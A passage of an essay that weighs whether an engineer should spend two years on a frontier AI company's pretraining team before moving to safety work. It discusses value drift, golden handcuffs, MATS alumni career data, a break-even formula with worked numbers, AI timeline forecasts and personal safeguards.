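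How much the engineer speeds up AI also depends on what the next candidate does instead. If that person joins a rival frontier company, the field gains an extra worker, but if they go to a bank, it gains only the difference in skill between the engineer and them. The engineer will rarely know which is more likely.

Replaceability also reduces the benefit of the plan. When a safety team later hires the engineer, it will probably turn someone else away. An engineer who counts only the difference between themselves and the next candidate at the pretraining team should make the same comparison for the safety job. The plan then depends on the two years making them much better than the other applicants, or on the safety team being unable to fill the post otherwise.

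### Todd's explanation of the disagreement

Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the disagreement about working at frontier companies stems from people's "P doom", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some people think catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is very unlikely to prevent it. They see an indefinite pause as the only option, and work at a frontier company as useless or harmful. Others think that nobody can really stop AI and that humanity will probably get through, so they want to improve the odds as much as possible and tend to be much keener on joining. Todd wants some people to build support for an international pause and others to prepare for a world without one.

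Respondents 3 and 5 expect disaster on the current path, as does Rogero. One reader complained that Rogero's post presents its advice as common sense for anyone worried about extinction, when the advice depends on much more pessimistic assumptions than most such people hold.

Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about the pretraining job, because the harm of acceleration depends on how much good an extra month would do. Respondent 8 does not believe that "shortening timelines today costs us that much safety", compared with being better prepared for the critical period. That view was easier to accept in 2023. In Todd's fastest scenario, as of May 2026, companies automate AI research within one to four years. If that happens, the engineer's work could shorten the critical period itself.

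## Whether people move to safety, and whether there is time

The engineer can make up for two years of speeding up AI only by moving to safety work early enough to matter. They may never move, or move too late, without ever deciding to drop the plan.

### How a planned move fails to happen

Respondent 4 in the anonymous survey by 80,000 Hours imagines someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills. This person befriends the AI researchers there, comes to appreciate the systems they build, and ends up saying that AI risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument for this that they would have accepted at the start. People who worry about AI call this value drift, meaning a change in someone's aims or beliefs caused by their surroundings and incentives instead of by good arguments.

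Respondent 4 says only that such a story would be unsurprising, while Respondent 1 claims to have seen something like it. In Respondent 1's experience, people at companies that work on capabilities tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. Respondent 1 guesses that motivated reasoning and conformity explain a significant part of this. Who joins may also explain some of it, since people who already expect alignment to be easy have less reason to refuse the job.

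80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It also points out that colleagues can change someone's mind with good arguments. An engineer may learn that a particular fear was mistaken, but drift would probably feel much the same to them.

The engineer could also keep all their beliefs and still not move. Respondent 1 warns that the inertia of a comfortable job with continual promotions can leave a person "never quite getting around to" the most important safety work. There will usually be another training run to finish before moving. After two years the engineer might also lead a small team, and moving to safety could mean becoming a junior researcher again.

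Rogero, who advises engineers against these jobs, thinks the pressure to advance the frontier can distort everything a company's employees think, do and say. He argues that the companies favour safety research that improves the next model or excuses further scaling, so moving to a safety team might not much change the effect of an engineer's work. But he also credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, so by his own account some good work gets done despite the pressure.

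Benjamin Todd describes nearly the opposite problem. He told The Cognitive Revolution that most people who disagree with their company's mission quit after only a couple of years, and gave OpenAI's safety-minded staff as an example. An engineer who resists drift might therefore leave about when the plan requires, but would still need a safety team to hire them.

### Pay, shares and exit terms

Pay at frontier companies often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years. Technology companies commonly do this with shares that vest, so employees come to own them in instalments. If the engineer's shares vested evenly over four years, leaving after two would mean giving up half of them. If the share price had more than doubled by then, that half would be worth more than the whole grant was at the start. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should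 because of these "golden handcuffs".

Keeping shares after leaving could also count against the engineer at the AI Security Institute or METR, which both test the companies' models. Governments and independent evaluators may worry about a recruit's history at a frontier company, especially if the recruit still owns part of it.

Exit terms can also restrict former staff. Employees who refused to sign OpenAI's old agreement not to criticise the company risked losing their equity, and those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. OpenAI has dropped the practice, but 80,000 Hours thinks a frontier company could still pressure former staff. The 80,000 Hours account dates from 2024, so the engineer should read the current contract, including any rules about selling shares, before accepting an offer.

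High pay can help the plan too. Someone who saves much of two years' salary can more easily afford to work for a government institute, which usually cannot match what the companies pay.

### How often people move

The most detailed career data come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

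The true share is probably higher. Two more alumni in capabilities work answered too late to be included, and counting them gives three out of 74, or about 4%. Alumni who had gone into capabilities may also have been less willing to tell a safety programme about it. A MATS staff member later wrote in an online discussion that the programme's longer-run career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, capabilities workers make up 11% of the two groups combined, compared with under 2% in the survey.

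These figures also depend on what people count as capabilities work. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one of the three alumni described their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", while another worked at an incubator on startups meant to improve AI safety. Some members of company safety teams ticked both the safety and capabilities boxes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS director Ryan Kidd said that all safety work is fundamentally capabilities work, because people want to build faster once they can steer a system.

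A larger survey by MATS in 2025 is less useful. It received 123 replies, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The results show whether people were at a frontier company, but not whether they worked on safety there. They are also inconsistent, as the share at AI safety organisations is "50–80%+" in the written summary but above 80% for every cohort in the table. For the latest cohort, the table shows 94% at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company.

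All of these surveys follow people who trained for safety first, whereas the engineer would start in capabilities. The 1.4% is therefore weak evidence of how many people in pretraining jobs later move to safety. The companies do not appear to publish figures on moves between their teams.

The engineer might also try to move to safety work and fail. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in summer 2026. For empirical research, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, and marked these down by 15% or 40% if the person's experience was not directly relevant. Machine learning and software engineering skills together made up only 28% of the score. MATS is a fellowship, and employers may hire differently, but a safety team that judged applicants in a similar way would give only partial credit for two years of pretraining work.

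Career plans often fail. Most participants in a later stage of the MATS programme hoped to join a frontier company, but *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports no clear case of anyone with that hope joining one. Some may have done so later.

### Careers in both directions

Nick Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, used to work on OpenAI's safety team, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. But he told 80,000 Hours that he worked on code models at OpenAI, so his work may have changed less than this suggests. The MATS graduate on Anthropic's pretraining team also went from safety to capabilities.

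Two of OpenAI's cofounders moved from capabilities work to safety work. Ilya Sutskever spent years making models more capable as the company's chief scientist, and began co-leading its superalignment team in 2023. John Schulman, known for his work on RL, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. About six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup that builds AI models.

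One MATS graduate who had left a job as a machine learning engineer told MATS that they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying, because the old job involved harder technical problems. This supports the idea that ordinary engineering jobs can teach more engineering than safety programmes do.

A handful of careers is not enough to estimate how often people move to safety work. Journalists report on cofounders who change teams, but not on engineers who meant to leave pretraining and didn't. Sutskever and Schulman could also choose their work far more freely than someone with two years' experience.

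There is better evidence that people inside the companies stay worried. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. With so many employees willing to say this in public, it is hard to believe that these jobs reliably extinguish concern. But signing didn't require changing jobs, so some signers may be just as worried as when they joined and no closer to leaving. We also can't tell from the number of signatures how many signers work on capabilities or once planned to move to safety.

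### The break-even arithmetic

Even an engineer who is likely to move to safety work needs enough time afterwards to benefit from the training. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that someone who spent a year becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost year after roughly four or five years. The person gives up one year's output during training and then produces an extra fifth of that amount each year, so they break even five years after the training ends, or six years after it starts.

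The engineer's plan needs a few more terms. Take one unit to be the good the engineer could do in a year of full-time safety work with today's skills. Then let

- s be the years spent learning
- g be the gain in yearly output from what they learn
- p be the chance that they actually move to safety
- T be the time horizon, the number of years in which their work can still affect how AI turns out
- b be their average yearly safety output over that time if they refuse the job.

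The plan does more good than refusing if

p(1 + g)(T − s) > bT

This leaves out the harm from speeding up AI, and any good the engineer does while working on capabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is six years, s is two and p is 0.7, though no survey supports the 0.7. Someone who already has a safety offer has a b of 1, so 1 + g must be more than 6 ÷ (0.7 × 4), or about 2.14, which means the two years would have to more than double their output. With a b of 0.5, output would have to rise by only about 7%.

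The engineer in the example has no safety offer, so b depends mostly on how long it would take to get one. If it took three years of applying, with no useful safety work in the meantime, b would be 0.5. If it took one year, b would be five-sixths and the required gain would be 79%. If it took two, the engineer would reach safety work at the same time by either route, but would still need a 43% gain to make up for the risk of never moving.

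The horizon matters too. With the same values for s and p, the required gains are:

| Time horizon | With a safety offer (b = 1) | At half that output (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years or less | Cannot pay off | Cannot pay off |
| 3 years | 329% | 114% |
| 4 years | 186% | 43% |
| 6 years | 114% | 7% |
| 10 years | 79% | None |

The formula treats every year as equally valuable, but Joseph gives reasons why later years could be worth more or less. He told 80,000 Hours that he probably had far more potential for impact in 2021, when perhaps tens of people worked on large language models, than in 2024, when thousands did. He had become better at his job, but the field had grown much faster. If safety work is similar, the early years the engineer gives up are worth more than the later ones.

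But Joseph expects safety work to be best targeted in the last year before AGI. If the sixth year counted three times as much as each of the others, the required gain for someone with a safety offer would fall from 114% to 90%.

### How much time is left

Forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's forecasters think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An engineer who started a pretraining job in January 2027 and stayed the planned two years would finish at the end of 2028. If these forecasts are right, the engineer would spend those years making models more capable, during what may be the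 most important period for safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows far more time. The institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens during this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Two years of training would be a small part of that time.

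The two groups were forecasting different things. AI could take over AI research long before it outperforms professionals in every office job, so their disagreement may be smaller than the gap between their dates. The institute also collected its answers in April and May, before much of the year's progress.

The engineer's time horizon is different from both dates. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that what matters is when a person's work can have the most effect, which for AI is probably the years just before and after AGI. If AI develops more slowly after that point, there could still be useful work 10 or 15 years later. In May 2026 he thought everyone should plan for at least five or ten years. The plan can work over that period for someone whose b is low, but the AI Futures Project has sharply shortened its forecasts since then.

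Someone who can't choose between the forecasts can average them. A 50% chance of having two years and a 50% chance of having ten gives the same result as six years for certain. However, this average counts a year of safety work equally in both cases. If AI is more dangerous when it arrives quickly, because fewer people are ready, the two-year case should count for more, which makes building skills first look worse.

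### What engineering skill will be worth

How much the engineer gains depends on which skills will still be scarce in 2029. As Infobae reported in October 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

AI is changing pretraining research in particular. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Joseph's team at Anthropic to start a group that will use Claude to speed up this research. Karpathy had already tried something similar with a system that ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements on its own. He said that applying these improvements to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. Much of what the engineer would hope to learn on a pretraining team is how to find such improvements.

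Some skills should stay useful longer than others. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. Its examples included optimisation, which is central to pretraining and infrastructure work. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries. Learning to make a training run more efficient by hand therefore looks like a poor use of time, and learning to decide which experiments are worth running, or whether to believe a surprising result, looks like a better one.

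Todd has argued that engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever. This may still be true in two years, but the engineer would need it to stay true well beyond that. AI agents may also help the plan by letting people learn faster, which would shorten s. But they may hurt it by letting someone outside a frontier company run experiments that once needed a team, which would raise b.

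The engineer should therefore ask the pretraining team what work its junior members do. Two years of choosing experiments and diagnosing failed runs could still be valuable to a safety team, but handing well-defined optimisation tasks to Claude for that long probably wouldn't be.

### Safeguards

80,000 Hours advises people who join a frontier company to keep friends outside it and stay in close contact with others who are trying to reduce the risks. It also recommends keeping savings and constantly asking themselves whether they could still leave. Researchers and engineers may be able to spend some of their work time with a safety-focused group. Respondent 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey would be most excited about alignment researchers who spend part of their careers at AI companies and part elsewhere.

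None of this advice comes with a test of whether it works. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes the closest thing to evidence for outside friends, a 2023 survey of career influences. Sixty per cent of respondents named a programme or organisation that Asya's grantmaking team was funding among their top four influences, and university groups were the most common. This suggests that contact with other concerned people can draw someone into the field, but it doesn't show that the same contact would persuade an engineer to leave a well-paid pretraining job.

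Friends and savings may not be enough to overcome inertia, but a written plan for when to leave could help. Before starting the job, the engineer would set a date for applying to safety teams and decide what to do if they all said no, such as moving to an ordinary software company. The engineer would also write down what evidence would justify staying, excluding a promotion or a new grant of shares, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. This could make it easier to notice drift from the plan, but the friend could not enforce it, and an engineer whose views had changed might decide that it no longer applied.

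These safeguards would not be hard to test. A researcher could ask people starting capabilities jobs whether they plan to move to safety and what precautions they are taking, then check where they work three years later. Without such a study, the engineer should redo the calculation with lower odds of moving. With a six-year horizon and a b of 0.5, a 50% chance of moving raises the required gain from 7% to 50%, and a 30% chance raises it to 150%.
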